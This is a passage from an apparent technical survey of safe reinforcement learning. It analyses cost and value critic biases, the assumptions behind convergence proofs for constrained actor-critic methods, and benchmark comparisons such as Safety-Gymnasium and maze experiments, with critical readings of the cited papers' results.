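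Two comparisons help explain the improvement. Taking the higher of two cost critics reduced the underestimation but did not remove it, and Gao and colleagues attribute what remained to correlation between the two networks. Replacing the intrinsic cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15 lowered reward, and 5 led to more violations than 3. A constant raises every estimate equally, so it makes the limit stricter but gives the policy no information about which states are dangerous.

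### Learning the distribution of costs

Li and colleagues address underestimation with an algorithm called COX-Q. Each of its critics predicts a set of quantiles, which describe the distribution of future cost, instead of a single average. COX-Q pools the quantiles from all its critics and can discard the lowest ones before computing the training target. For example, if eight of ten equally likely outcomes have no cost and two have a cost of 10, discarding the two lowest outcomes raises the average from 2 to 2.5.

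COX-Q also changes how the agent explores. Where the estimated cost is within the limit, the agent tries actions with higher estimated reward. Where it is over the limit, the agent looks for a change in the action that would improve both reward and cost, and makes that change smaller if the predicted cost would exceed the limit. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this control works only as well as the cost estimate.

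On speed-limited robot tasks, where the agent receives a cost of 1 for each step above the speed limit, COX-Q combined high reward with test costs close to zero, leaving most of its allowed cost unused. The paper gives the allowed cost as 5 per episode in one place and 25 in another. Even the higher figure lets an agent break the speed limit in only 2.5% of an episode's 1,000 steps, so leaving most of it unused probably sacrifices little reward.

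Costs were rarer in the five navigation tasks. Discarding quantiles could slow learning there, so COX-Q kept them all and trained the actor and multiplier on a cautious estimate based on the worst outcomes. The bias in its cost estimates approached zero by the end of training, while the other methods' estimates were too high or unstable. Early in training, however, COX-Q also underestimated cost, and it broke the cost limit during that period. Adding the exploration rule to the quantile critics made little difference. Li and colleagues conclude that underestimation is the main obstacle when costs are rare, and suggest replaying rare events more often.

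They also found that CAL's usual setting of 20 updates per step quickly made policies too cautious in their tasks, so they reduced it to one. The right amount of caution seems to depend on how much information the cost provides. In Wu and colleagues' speed-limited tasks, the cost was the robot's actual speed, which provides information at every step, while a cost that is usually zero provides much less.

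The clearest figures on excessive caution come from a driving simulator. Each vehicle had 60 seconds to reach its goal and incurred a cost of 10 for colliding, leaving the road or committing a serious traffic violation. The table gives the number of unsafe episodes and timeouts in 2,000 test drives. SACLag is a Lagrangian version of SAC without CAL's quadratic penalty. TQC-ORAC uses quantile critics like COX-Q's but explores differently.

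| Scenario | Outcome | SACLag | CAL | TQC-ORAC | COX-Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | Unsafe | 196 | 193 | 100 | 103 |
| Overtaking | Timeout | 2 | 1 | 887 | 0 |
| Intersection | Unsafe | 53 | 24 | 19 | 14 |
| Intersection | Timeout | 0 | 1 | 12 | 0 |
| T-junction | Unsafe | 81 | 36 | 33 | 21 |
| T-junction | Timeout | 0 | 17 | 86 | 5 |

In the overtaking scenario, TQC-ORAC and COX-Q were about equally safe, but TQC-ORAC failed to finish 44% of its drives. COX-Q's safety therefore did not come merely from more cautious driving. During training, however, CAL had the fewest unsafe events in all three scenarios. At the intersection, it had 739, compared with 1,123 for COX-Q and 3,589 for TQC-ORAC.

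Each method had only one training run, so small differences mean little. The cost limit was 0.01 per episode, which allows one unsafe episode in 1,000. COX-Q's best result, at the intersection, was seven in 1,000, so even the best policy far exceeded the limit.

### A certificate loss inside the critic

A critic trained with an added certificate loss has to fit both the expected return and the certificate's condition. If the true value function violates the condition, the critic has to compromise between the two, and bootstrapping can make the resulting error in its value estimates much larger than one would expect from the loss weights.

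Consider a single state that always returns to itself, with a reward of 1 per step and γ = 0.9. Its true value v is 10. Suppose an extra quadratic loss with weight w = 0.1 pulls the estimate V towards b = 6. In plain regression, where the target is the true value of 10, the best estimate is

(10 + 0.1 × 6)/1.1 = 9.6

With bootstrapping, the target is 1 + 0.9V, which falls as V falls. The estimate stops moving when the pull towards this target balances the pull towards b:

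(r + γV) − V = w(V − b)

Let e be the bias, so that V = v − e. Since r = (1 − γ)v, the left side equals (1 − γ)e and the right side equals w(v − b) − we. Solving for e gives

e = w(v − b)/(1 − γ + w)

Here the bias is 0.1 × 4/0.2 = 2, so the estimate is 8. The same weight caused an error of only 0.4 in regression. With γ = 0.99 and the same v and b, the bias would be 3.6, and the estimate would be close to 6. The bias is larger than in regression because the bootstrapped target moves with the estimate, so only a fraction 1 − γ of any error is left to correct it.

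A hinge loss removes the bias in states that satisfy the condition, but it can worsen the ranking of states. Suppose one state has a value of 10 and violates the condition, while a neighbouring state has a value of 9 and satisfies it. If the loss lowers the first state's estimate to 8, the policy will prefer the worse state. Kushwaha and Biron report a related problem with Lyapunov terms in the reward, where performance is sensitive to the weight and the discounting assumptions.

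An inaccurate critic may be good enough for stability alone. *Continuous-Time Critic as a Lyapunov Function* (2026) places its stability condition on how the current critic changes over time and doesn't require the critic to converge to the optimal value. Osinenko and colleagues note that the choice of critic loss in CALF doesn't prevent stabilisation but may affect the quality of learning. Passing a stability test is therefore weak evidence that the critic estimates reward correctly.

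Designers can avoid this bias by keeping the certificate out of the critic's loss. *Lyapunov-based reinforcement learning for distributed control with stability guarantee* (2024) trains its critics only on the temporal-difference error. It then uses the resulting values as Lyapunov functions and enforces the stability conditions through the actors. Zhang and colleagues put the certificate in a separate network.

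Other designers distort the critic on purpose. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (Tao, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) trains policies from a fixed dataset. A generative model proposes actions that are unsafe or missing from the data, and training lowers their reward estimates and raises their cost estimates. The policy should then avoid these actions, so their distorted values seldom spread through bootstrapping. But if the algorithm wrongly labels a good action as unsafe, the policy will avoid that too, and the algorithm can't correct the error by trying the action because it learns only from the fixed dataset.

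Few studies measure this bias directly. A good test would hold the policy fixed, train its critic with and without the certificate loss, and compare both critics' estimates with the returns of sampled episodes, much as Wu and colleagues and Gao and colleagues did for cost. If an experiment reports only the final reward, readers can't tell whether the critic was distorted or the policy gave up reward for stability.

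### Shared layers and safer data

Even critics with separate targets can interfere with each other if they share layers. *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* (2026) uses one network to encode the state of a power grid for both a reward critic and a safety critic, and trains all three with a joint loss modelled on the Lagrangian. The shared encoder has to keep the information each critic needs.

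As an extreme case, suppose the reward and cost critics share layers that produce one number per state, and each critic multiplies that number by its own weight. State A has a reward value of 10 and a cost value of 0, while state B has a reward value of 0 and a cost value of 10. One number per state can't represent both patterns. If the joint loss multiplies the cost critic's squared error by λ, the best fit for λ below 1 predicts reward perfectly and predicts zero cost for both states. For λ above 1, the best fit predicts cost perfectly and predicts zero reward for both states. A second number per state would remove the conflict. Real networks have far more capacity, but they also have to represent far more states.

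Sharing can also help, because both critics' estimates depend on where the robot and the obstacles are. In Li and colleagues' driving experiments, the reward and cost critics share most of their network, and COX-Q still performed well. But the paper doesn't compare this design with separate networks, so it doesn't show whether sharing helped or hurt.

The cost critic can also become less accurate as the policy becomes safer. Suppose 1 in 100 stored transitions involves a hazard and each update uses 256 transitions, so an average update includes two or three hazardous ones. If a safer policy reduces the share to 1 in 10,000, only about one update in 39 includes any. The critic then trains almost entirely on safe states and may gradually come to underestimate the cost of hazardous ones, after which the policy returns to them.

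Gao and colleagues suggest that MICE's memory helps prevent such forgetting, but their experiments don't test this separately. The memory holds only unsafe states visited by the previous policy, so it may offer little protection against a hazard that the agent has long avoided.

TQC-ORAC and COX-Q use similar critics but explore differently, so comparing them gives some indirect evidence that data collection matters. Without measurements of the critics' errors, though, it's unclear how much of the difference in their results comes from the value estimates.

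### What "value function interference" means

Vamplew and colleagues use the term "value function interference" for a different problem, which arises when an agent stores average results for several objectives and then applies a non-linear formula to the averages. This problem involves neither shared layers nor a constraint loss.

In one example with three objectives, the user's satisfaction is twice the first objective minus the product of the other two. One action gives (7, −1, −5) or (7, −5, −1) with equal probability. Either result has a satisfaction of 14 − 5 = 9, but their average, (7, −3, −3), has a satisfaction of only 5. Another action always gives (8, −3, −3), which has a satisfaction of 7. An agent that calculates satisfaction from each action's average result therefore chooses the second action, even though the first always satisfies the user more.

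The experiments used tabular Q-learning, which stores an estimate for every action, with 100 trials of 500 episodes for each combination of settings. With learning rates of 0.7 or less, all but one trial ended with the wrong action. Higher rates sometimes led to the right action, because the estimate stayed close to the latest result instead of the average.

The problem can also occur in a deterministic environment. If the agent chooses at random between two later actions that are equally good but have different results, the value of the earlier state becomes a misleading average. Always breaking ties the same way reduced the share of trials that ended with a wrong policy by almost 30 percentage points. Some errors remained because the agent's preferred action kept changing during learning.

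Vamplew and colleagues show that this interference doesn't affect the choice of action if the formula is linear. A Lagrangian with a fixed λ is linear in reward and cost, so these results don't show that it has the same problem. Checking a limit on average cost also requires only the average, but checking a limit on every episode requires more information. For example, if one action costs 0 or 10 with equal probability and another always costs 5, an ordinary cost critic gives both a value of 5, although only the second always meets a limit of 5. Vamplew and colleagues suggest learning the whole distribution of outcomes, which would let the agent tell such actions apart.

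## What do convergence proofs assume about value estimates?

Any convergence proof for these methods must address the critic errors described in the last section. Some proofs assume exact values. Others let the critic converge before the policy changes, include a bounded critic error in the final guarantee, or analyze a critic that takes one step for every policy step. The assumption determines how far a theorem applies to deep reinforcement learning with replayed data, in which networks train on transitions collected by older policies.

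### Exact values

The last-iterate guarantees of Ding and colleagues assume exact gradients, so every update uses the current policy's true reward and cost values. This assumption isolates the interaction between the policy and the multiplier. It is realistic for a small problem with known transition probabilities, where a computer can solve the Bellman equation. A network trained on replayed data never produces exact values, and because the analysis doesn't include a learned critic, it can't show how a constraint distorts the critic's estimates.

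### A critic that settles first

Because RCPO updates its critic fastest, Tessler and colleagues treat it in their proof as already converged whenever the actor moves.

Panda and Bhatnagar (2023), in *Finite-Time Analysis of Three-Timescale Constrained Actor-Critic...*, measure how nearly the critic settles. Their critic is linear: it describes each state by a fixed list of features and estimates the value as a weighted sum of them. Let v be the list of weights. For a fixed policy and multiplier, the average critic update points in the direction b + Av, where A depends on the features and the states visited, and b also depends on the penalised cost. The critic settles at the v* that solves

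Av* + b = 0

The proof relies on A being negative definite, which means the update always pulls v back towards v*. A change in the multiplier then moves v* by at most a constant times that change, so the critic's target changes slowly when the multiplier does.

When the step sizes shrink like t^(−0.4) for the critic, t^(−0.6) for the actor and 1/t for the multiplier, the smallest squared gradient of the Lagrangian in the first t steps shrinks like t^(−0.4), so halving it takes about 5.7 times as many steps. A further error remains if the features can't represent the true values.

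A small gradient is a weak guarantee because it doesn't imply that the policy meets the limit. In the running example, the gradient is zero at λ = 1 for every x. The circling path in the section on oscillation therefore satisfies the theorem's criterion when it passes through x = 0.9 and λ = 1, where the cost is 80% over the limit. Another problem is that the natural-gradient version of the algorithm requires a matrix built from a single state and action to be positive definite, which is possible only if the policy has one parameter.

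Deep training with replayed data doesn't meet the main assumption either. A network's features change as it learns, and the stored data contain states in different proportions than the current policy visits them. Each of these can prevent A from being negative definite.

### A bounded error carried to the end

A proof can instead allow for errors in the critic's estimates and track how much they weaken the guarantee. CRPO's neural-network theorem does this, as does *Global Convergence for Average Reward Constrained MDPs with Primal-Dual Actor Critic Algorithm* (2025), which proves a convergence rate of about 1/√T for a min-max method, matching the theoretical lower bound.

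*Hierarchical Multilevel Monte Carlo for Order-Optimal Neural Actor-Critic in Average-Reward CMDPs* (Naskar and Aggarwal, 2026) extends the 1/T^(1/2) rate to neural critics. The best earlier rate for neural critics in this setting was 1/T^(1/4). Ignoring constants, the new bound after a million steps is 0.001, compared with 0.032 for the earlier one.

The proof allows for a noisy critic, because noise averages out over many policy updates, but it requires the critic's average error to be very small. Training the critic for long enough to achieve this would use too much data at every policy update. The algorithm therefore randomises the training length, starting with the estimate after H steps. With probability 1/2 it continues to 2H steps and adds twice the change in the estimate from H to 2H. With probability 1/4 it continues to 4H and adds four times the change from 2H to 4H, and so on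 up to a maximum. On average, the H-step estimate plus these corrections equals the estimate after the longest run. Each possible length adds about H steps to the average training length, because longer runs are proportionally rarer.

The policy and multiplier use the same step size, and reward and cost have separate critics. The proof requires data from the current policy. It also assumes that the agent keeps returning to every state under every policy, which rules out a robot that can't get up after a fall. The guarantee applies to the average over training, not the last iterate. Its error bound includes the square root of the critic's mean squared approximation error, so a mean squared error of 0.01 leaves a term of 0.1 however long training lasts.

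The theorem also requires extremely wide networks. The proof keeps the weights close to their random starting values, where a wide network behaves almost like a linear function of its weights (the neural tangent kernel regime). The required width grows in proportion to the number of steps, T, so a million steps would need layers about a million units wide, with about a trillion weights between each adjacent pair. The stated complexity counts only samples, not computation or memory.

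Tran and colleagues, whose last-iterate rate appeared earlier, come closest to covering replayed data. Their algorithm can keep every past episode, and it uses one step size for the policy and multiplier. At each policy update, it refits separate critics for reward, constraints and entropy, working backwards from the last step of an episode so that no estimate appears in its own target. This removes the feedback that makes ordinary bootstrapping fragile. If the actor can represent its ideal updates exactly, reusing the data reduces the number of episodes needed for an error of ε from about 1/ε¹⁰ to about 1/ε⁶.

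The theorem requires the critic's estimates to err on the high side, have bounded total error, and not become too large. To show that these conditions hold with previously collected data, Tran and colleagues assume that the critic's function class can represent the result of one Bellman step from any bounded function of the next state. A neural network of ordinary size isn't guaranteed to satisfy this assumption, and they leave neural actor-critic methods to future work.

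### Deliberate overestimation of danger

Tran and colleagues' optimistic critics overestimate how well a policy meets its constraints. By contrast, CSC, the method in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), deliberately trains a safety critic to overestimate the probability of a catastrophic failure. An extra term in the critic's loss raises the estimates for actions the current policy would choose and lowers them for actions in the stored data.

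Before acting, the agent samples up to 100 actions and looks for one whose estimated risk is below a threshold. A multiplier also penalises estimated risk during policy updates, and a separate limit δ restricts how far each update can move the policy. The first theorem bounds the new policy's probability of failure, with high confidence, by

χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ)·γM/(1 − γ)²

Here χ is the permitted failure probability, ζ is the sampling error, Δ is the average overestimate, and M is the largest expected cost advantage of the new policy in any state. The last term accounts for the new policy visiting different states from the old one. With γ = 0.99, an overestimate of 0.001 lowers the bound by 0.1.

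The last term is usually far too large for the bound to be useful, though. The bound is on a probability, but with δ = 0.01 and M = 0.01, the term is 14. M is unknown before the update, so Bharadhwaj and colleagues use its worst case, 2. Cancelling the term then requires an overestimate of 28. Their critic's estimates can't exceed 1, which limits Δ to 2, so δ would have to be below about 0.00005. The proof also assumes that every action passes the risk check, but the algorithm takes the least risky sampled action when none passes.

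The second theorem bounds how far the policy's reward is from the best achievable. Compared with the bound for unconstrained training, it has an additional term

K · (sum of all multipliers so far)/(ηT)

where η is the learning rate, T is the number of updates, and K is larger for stricter limits. This term is the theoretical cost of safety. Overestimation itself doesn't increase it. In the detailed version of the theorem, Δ enters K with a minus sign, so more overestimation makes the bound smaller. The theorem therefore misses the obvious cost of caution, which is that the policy avoids actions that are actually safe.

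λ rises whenever the policy violates the limit, which contradicts Bharadhwaj and colleagues' argument that the sum of multipliers stays bounded because λ only falls during training. In the running example, λ has to average about 1, so the additional term would approach K/η instead of zero. Their proof also bounds the difference between two quantities by doubling an upper bound on each, which isn't valid without a lower bound.

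The experiments are better evidence for the trade-off. In simulated navigation, manipulation and walking tasks, stricter limits reduced failures and slowed the growth in reward. Failures still occurred with a limit of zero. Bharadhwaj and colleagues attribute them mainly to network errors early in training, which they say the theory can't precisely account for.

### One critic step per policy step

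*Single-Loop Deep Actor-Critic for Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Provable Convergence* (Wang, Liu and Lin, 2023) analyses SLDAC, an algorithm that updates its policy before its critics have converged. At each iteration, SLDAC observes one transition and takes one temporal-difference step for each critic. It then builds convex approximations of the objective and the constraints around the current policy. If some policy satisfies the approximate constraints, SLDAC moves part of the way towards the best such policy. Otherwise, it moves towards the policy whose largest constraint violation is smallest. Multipliers appear only within this approximate problem, which SLDAC solves completely at every iteration, so they have no separate timescale.

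Each value function has two networks. The first learns from new transitions, and the second keeps a slow average of the first one's weights and supplies estimates to the actor. For critic step size η, averaging rate ν, policy step size β and network width m, the critic's error after t iterations is at most a constant times

m^(−1/6)·√(log m) + (1 − ν)^(t^0.215)/√ν + √(ν/η) + m√(νη)·t^0.215 + mη·t^(−0.57) + mηβ·t^0.86

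The first term comes from treating the network as linear. To bound the rest, the proof compares the real critic with an imaginary one for which the policy stopped changing t^0.43 iterations earlier. The gap between the two critics measures the effect of the policy's movement, which gives the last term. The gap between the imaginary critic and the true values measures the effect of too few updates.

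Apart from the first two terms, the slowest term falls like t^(−0.1) with the paper's example step sizes, so halving it takes about 1,000 times as many iterations. With the same step sizes, the second term as printed grows over the iterations. The exponent was probably meant to be half of t^0.43, but even then the term would keep growing until about iteration 10¹⁶².

The main theorem concerns any policy that the iterates keep returning to. If training starts from a policy that meets every constraint, and some policy meets them all with slack, this limiting policy approximately satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions. These require that the policy meets the constraints and that no small change would improve the objective without breaking one. A KKT point may be only locally optimal. If training starts from a policy that breaks a constraint, the algorithm can get stuck at a policy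 that still breaks one, where no small change reduces the violation.

"Approximately" means up to an error of order m^(−1/6)·√(log m), which shrinks very slowly as the network width m grows. Ignoring the constant factor, this error is 0.98 for a width of 128 and 0.37 for a width of one million. The proof also assumes that the linearised network can represent the true values of every policy exactly.

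The step sizes and data use that the theorem assumes are equally far from ordinary deep training. With the example step sizes, the policy's step is about 1/30,000 of the critic's after a million iterations, so the two learn at very different speeds even though the algorithm is "single-loop". The critic uses only new observations, and the actor may reuse only a number of recent ones proportional to log t, which is about 14 after a million iterations. In their simulations, Wang and colleagues used networks of width 128, a fixed critic step and stores of 500 to 30,000 observations. SLDAC did better than PPO-Lagrangian and CPO in these simulations, but the theorem doesn't explain why.

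### The missing combination

Many practical algorithms combine three features: a constraint loss that affects the reward critic, a multiplier that changes about as fast as the policy, and data from older policies. The table shows how the main analyses treat each one.

| Analysis | Extra constraint loss on a critic | Multiplier | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda and Bhatnagar | None, but one critic learns the penalised cost | Slowest | Current policy |
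| Naskar and Aggarwal | None | Same step size as policy | Current policy |
| Tran and colleagues | None | Same step size as policy | All past episodes allowed |
| Wang and colleagues | None | Solved fully at each iteration | New for critic, recent for actor |
| Bharadhwaj and colleagues | On the safety critic only | Assumed only to fall | Stored data |

None of these theorems covers all three features, and none covers a constraint loss on the reward critic or on layers it shares. Such a theorem may exist elsewhere. CALF, described earlier, constrains its critic and has a stability proof, but the guarantee comes from a backup controller and doesn't bound the error in the critic's values.

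Putting the multiplier λ into the reward is easier to analyse than adding a loss, because a critic trained on r − λc still satisfies a Bellman equation, so the standard theory applies for each fixed λ. The same is true in *Improving Sample Complexity of Critic-Actor Algorithms* (2025), where the value function also depends on the current multipliers.

### Why the standard arguments fail

An added loss first changes where the critic settles. In the linear setting of Panda and Bhatnagar, suppose the update pulls v back towards v* with strength at least k. Now add a convex certificate loss with weight w, and let g be the size of its gradient at v*. The new settling point is then at most

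wg/k

away from v*. In the last section's one-state example, w = 0.1, g = 4 and k = 1 − γ = 0.1, so the limit is 4, and the actual bias was 2. With data from the current policy and a fixed convex loss, the critic therefore still converges, but to biased values.

With replayed data, it may not converge at all. Suppose state 1 leads to a target state that repeats forever, with a reward of 0 in state 1 and 1 per step at the target. With γ = 0.99, their true values V₁ and V₂ are 99 and 100. A designer wants the critic to show clear progress towards the target and penalises it if V₂ is below 1.2V₁, using the loss

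(w/2) · max(0, 1.2V₁ − V₂)²

The Bellman update and gradient descent on this loss would each converge alone, but together they can form a feedback loop. Bootstrapping pulls V₁ towards 0.99V₂, and the loss raises V₂ because 1.2V₁ is then about 1.19V₂. If both states appear equally often in the data, the estimates grow without limit for any w above about 0.058. With w = 0.1 and a step size of 0.1, they eventually double about every 1,200 updates.

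If the target state appears at least 14 times as often as state 1, the estimates no longer diverge. An agent that reaches the target and stays there for 100 steps would produce such data, but a replay buffer that balances the two states would not.

A multiplier makes this worse. In Panda and Bhatnagar's analysis, λ changes b but not A, so it moves the critic's target without affecting stability. When λ is the weight on a certificate loss, it also changes the matrix that determines stability. In the two-state example, the true values violate the condition under every policy, so λ would keep rising past 0.058.

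The updates also aren't gradient descent on a single loss, so a proof can't simply show that some overall loss falls at every step. In gradient descent on a single loss, the effect of V₂ on the update of V₁ must equal the effect of V₁ on the update of V₂. But the Bellman part of the V₁ update depends on V₂, while the Bellman part of the V₂ update doesn't depend on V₁. When the critics share layers, training the cost critic also changes the reward critic's features, so A keeps changing even when the policy and λ are fixed.

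### What a useful theorem would bound

The framework of Tran and colleagues allows for critic errors, but the errors from a certificate loss don't satisfy its assumptions. Their proof requires value estimates that err on the high side, while a certificate loss can lower them, as in the one-state example, where the estimate fell from 10 to 8. The proof also requires errors that shrink with more data. A permanent bias of size B would add a term proportional to √(B/τ) to the bound on the final policy's reward loss and constraint violation, where τ is the regularisation weight. Ignoring constants, a bias of only 0.0001 with τ = 0.01 would add 0.1.

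A useful theorem would therefore allow errors in both directions. For every multiplier reached in training, it would bound the reward critic's bias in terms of the loss weight, the conflict between the certificate and the true values, and the mix of stored data. That bound should then limit the last policy's reward loss and constraint violation, and let designers estimate the largest safe weight before training starts (0.058 in the two-state example).

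## Which approach does best in experiments?

No theorem in the last section covers deep reinforcement learning as people usually practise it, so the choice between methods rests mostly on experiments. Most of these use the same few simulated robots, and few compare all three families. Some published rankings also look doubtful on a closer reading of the numbers.

### The usual test beds

OpenAI released Safety Gym in 2019 with three simulated robots and three tasks: reaching goals, pressing buttons and pushing boxes. *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022) described it as one of the most popular public benchmarks in the field, but it relied on a physics interface that its developers stopped updating after 2021.

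Its main successor is *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). In the navigation tasks, a robot must avoid obstacles such as hazardous areas, fragile vases and moving objects. In the velocity tasks, it earns reward for running forward and incurs a cost for going too fast. The usual limit is an average cost of 25 per episode. Researchers usually evaluate algorithms by their undiscounted reward and cost over whole episodes, although most algorithms train on discounted values.

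Researchers often run algorithms from the OmniSafe library on these tasks. *OmniSafe* (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) lists six min-max methods that train on fresh data but only one alternating method, CRPO. In the survey by Wachi and colleagues, CRPO is also the only one of OmniSafe's online methods for limiting expected total cost that has a guarantee of near-optimal reward. Comparisons that use the library therefore mostly test methods without such a guarantee.

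### Meeting the limit by doing very little

The Safety-Gymnasium paper compares eight constrained methods on 20 navigation tasks and six velocity tasks, and reports reward as a fraction of what unconstrained PPO earns. For five of these methods, the table below shows the number of tasks on which average cost stayed within the limit. The last column counts only navigation tasks on which the method also earned at least a quarter of PPO's reward, an arbitrary but modest requirement. "Lag" means a standard learned multiplier and "PID" a PID-controlled one. TRPO, like PPO, limits how far each update can move the policy.

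| Method | Velocity: within limit (of 6) | Velocity: average reward | Navigation: within limit (of 20) | Navigation: within limit with useful reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lag | 5 | 0.55 | 14 | 7 |
| TRPO-Lag | 4 | 0.57 | 8 | 7 |
| CPPO-PID | 6 | 0.61 | 9 | 2 |
| RCPO | 6 | 0.53 | 7 | 6 |
| CPO | 6 | 0.54 | 8 | 5 |

On the velocity tasks, the methods perform similarly. On the navigation tasks, PPO-Lag seems to do much better than the others, but TRPO-Lag matches it once we require some reward. On one button-pressing task, PPO-Lag incurred less than half the permitted cost but received only 1% of PPO's reward.

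Ji and colleagues report that PID control reduced the time spent far above the cost limit during training, but CPPO-PID's final policies met the limit on fewer navigation tasks than PPO-Lag's. Ji and colleagues also write that every constrained method met the limit on the velocity tasks, but in their table TRPO-Lag's cost on the humanoid task is 2.4 times the limit.

The results also depend on which implementation researchers use. On a task where a simple robot must reach goals, PPO-Lag in the Safety-Gymnasium team's own library earned 47% of PPO's reward, and its cost was 1.5 times the limit. In OpenAI's older code, it earned 66% of PPO's reward, with a cost of 0.77 times the limit. These figures come from ten evaluations over three seeds, so chance may explain part of the difference.

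### CRPO and learned multipliers in the same maze

The Safety-Gymnasium comparison includes neither CRPO nor a fixed penalty. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists eight constrained baselines across three test beds, but no alternating method. *SafeOR-Gym* (2025) applies CRPO, learned multipliers and an adaptive penalty to operations research problems. *CRAX* (2026) has the broadest design, comparing a fixed penalty, an increasing penalty, CRPO, and learned multipliers with and without PID control, all with a limit of 25 and 128 evaluation episodes. It measures the final policy's reward and cost, but not harm during training.

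*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler, 2026) compared CRPO with several min-max methods in small mazes and counted safe successes during training. The agent earns 1 at the goal and loses 0.01 per step, so an agent that fails to reach the goal within the full 1,000 steps scores −10. The safety limit is 5 steps in marked areas per episode.

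Each method trained for 500,000 steps with ten seeds. The table gives the interquartile mean, which excludes the best and worst quarters of the runs. A "safe goal" is a training episode that reached the goal within the cost limit.

| Method | One room: final reward, cost | One room: safe goals | Two rooms: final reward, cost | Two rooms: safe goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRPO | 0.8, 9.3 | 1,690 | −10.0, 0.3 | 4 |
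| PPO-Lag | 0.9, 18.0 | 1,012 | 0.7, 36.7 | 4 |
| RCPO | 0.9, 18.3 | 448 | 0.7, 35.7 | 4 |
| TRPO-PID | 0.7, 0.3 | 6,899 | −10.0, 0.0 | 0 |
| SafeDQN | 0.7, 5.2 | 8,164 | −4.9, 3.2 | 98 |
| SafeDSR | 0.3, 4.0 | 3,792 | 0.2, 2.8 | 2,138 |

PPO-Lag and RCPO earn the most reward in both mazes, but they incur about four to seven times the permitted cost. TRPO-PID has the lowest cost in both, although its final policies never reach the goal in the two-room maze. CRPO exceeds the cost limit in the one-room maze and makes no progress in the two-room maze, so these results don't reproduce the advantage that Xu and colleagues found for it on their two small tasks.

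The last two rows are new methods. SafeDQN trains a single critic on r − λc. SafeDSR learns a "successor representation", the discounted total M(s, a) of the features that the agent will encounter after taking action a in state s. Separate weights, w_r and w_c, convert features into reward and cost, so the values of reward and cost are M·w_r and M·w_c. As with separate reward and cost critics, a new λ takes effect immediately. If the hazards move, the designer can start by retraining only the weights. In tests with rearranged hazards, SafeDSR found new paths to the goal this way.

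SafeDSR's lead in the two-room maze fits the earlier argument for keeping λ out of the critic's target. But SafeDQN did better in the one-room maze, and SafeDSR used larger batches and ten updates per training step. In the three-room maze, SafeDSR was the only method with more than a few safe goals, but its final cost was 5.8, slightly over the limit.

Girstl and colleagues acknowledge that they tuned SafeDSR and ran the library methods at default settings. They suspect that those methods' main problem was exploration. Giving the methods five times as many steps helped little. SafeDSR and SafeDQN took a random action at least 25% of the time during training, which made them more likely to find a way round the hazards.

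In the one-room maze, the results for two of the baselines, RCPO and TRPO-Lag, are also identical to the last digit, so the two were effectively the same algorithm. Their results are little evidence about the three timescales in the original RCPO.

The interquartile mean also hides failures. In one room, CRPO's interquartile mean reward is 0.8, but its ordinary mean is −1.4, about what eight successful runs and two that never reached the goal would give.

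### One training run and a different policy at test time

*Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents FCPO, which combines an exact penalty for excess cost with a limit on how far each update moves the policy. Within each update, FCPO also uses an augmented Lagrangian to adjust a multiplier. The resulting weight on cost depends on past violations, the current violation and how the violation is changing. Sun and colleagues compare this to a PID controller. One of their baselines, P3O, uses an exact penalty without this multiplier.

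The table shows reward and cost on five of their eight tasks, with a cost limit of 25.

| Task | CPO | CPPO-PID | P3O | FCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointCircle | 87.0, 15.0 | 86.6, 46.9 | 56.1, 1.0 | 96.2, 13.7 |
| PointGoal | 20.0, 26.5 | 9.4, 28.6 | 0.8, 27.9 | 21.3, 29.8 |
| CarGoal | 22.5, 30.3 | 12.2, 24.6 | −0.1, 15.7 | 24.0, 31.4 |
| Ant velocity | 3,031, 14.3 | 3,271, 30.0 | 2,790, 7.1 | 3,336, 17.1 |
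| Swimmer velocity | 39.5, 26.7 | 41.3, 23.2 | 21.1, 42.9 | 147.4, 19.4 |

FCPO earned the most reward on all eight tasks and met the cost limit on six, but it exceeded the limit on PointGoal and CarGoal. The paper's rule is to choose the method with the highest reward within the limit or, if no method is within it, the one with the lowest cost. By that rule, CPO is best on PointGoal and CPPO-PID is best on CarGoal.

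The training curves cover five runs per method, but this table comes from one training seed tested with ten evaluation seeds, so it doesn't show how reliably each method trains. CPO and P3O also have identical means and standard deviations on the CarCircle task, which may be a copying error.

Another problem is that Sun and colleagues switched off the policy's randomness for the test. FCPO's PointCircle reward was about 47 during training and 96 afterwards, and they attribute the gap to removing the randomness. This can be a serious change in a constrained problem because the best policy may need to randomise. In the running example, a policy with x = 0.49 would become "always slow", and one with x = 0.51 would become "always fast", which has twice the permitted cost.

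We can't rank methods by collecting scores from separate papers, because differences between set-ups can be larger than differences between methods. On the swimmer, CPPO-PID's reward was 41 in this comparison but 91 in OmniSafe's. FCPO's reward of 147 also exceeds the 120 for *unconstrained* PPO in OmniSafe's tests.

### Averages that hide the worst episodes

CPO's average cost on PointCircle is 15, well below the limit, but its standard deviation is 59. Costs can't be negative, so at least one result must have been around 250, ten times the limit. By the same calculation, FCPO had at least one result above 50.

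*SB-TRPO* (2025), which addresses hard constraints, reports the probability of safe behaviour alongside average cost. A lower average cost does not always mean a higher probability of safety. PPO-Lag had an average cost of 22 on a circling task and 2.9 on a speed-limited hopper, but its probability of being safe was higher on the circling task (0.86 versus 0.58). This is possible because many small violations can add up to less cost than a few large ones.

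The distribution of costs matters as well as the average. *SHAPO* (2026) adds a modified policy update to existing safe methods. The original methods reduced average cost but still had some very costly episodes, which the modified versions reduced more consistently. *SHAPO* also notes that the initial multiplier affects how Lagrangian methods trade reward against safety, so results from a single starting value may reflect that value as much as the method.

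Measuring only the final policy misses harm done while the system is learning. In the driving tests described earlier, COX-Q produced safer final policies than CAL but more unsafe events during training. A company training in a simulator would probably prefer COX-Q, while one training on real roads might prefer CAL.

### Comparing rewards at equal cost

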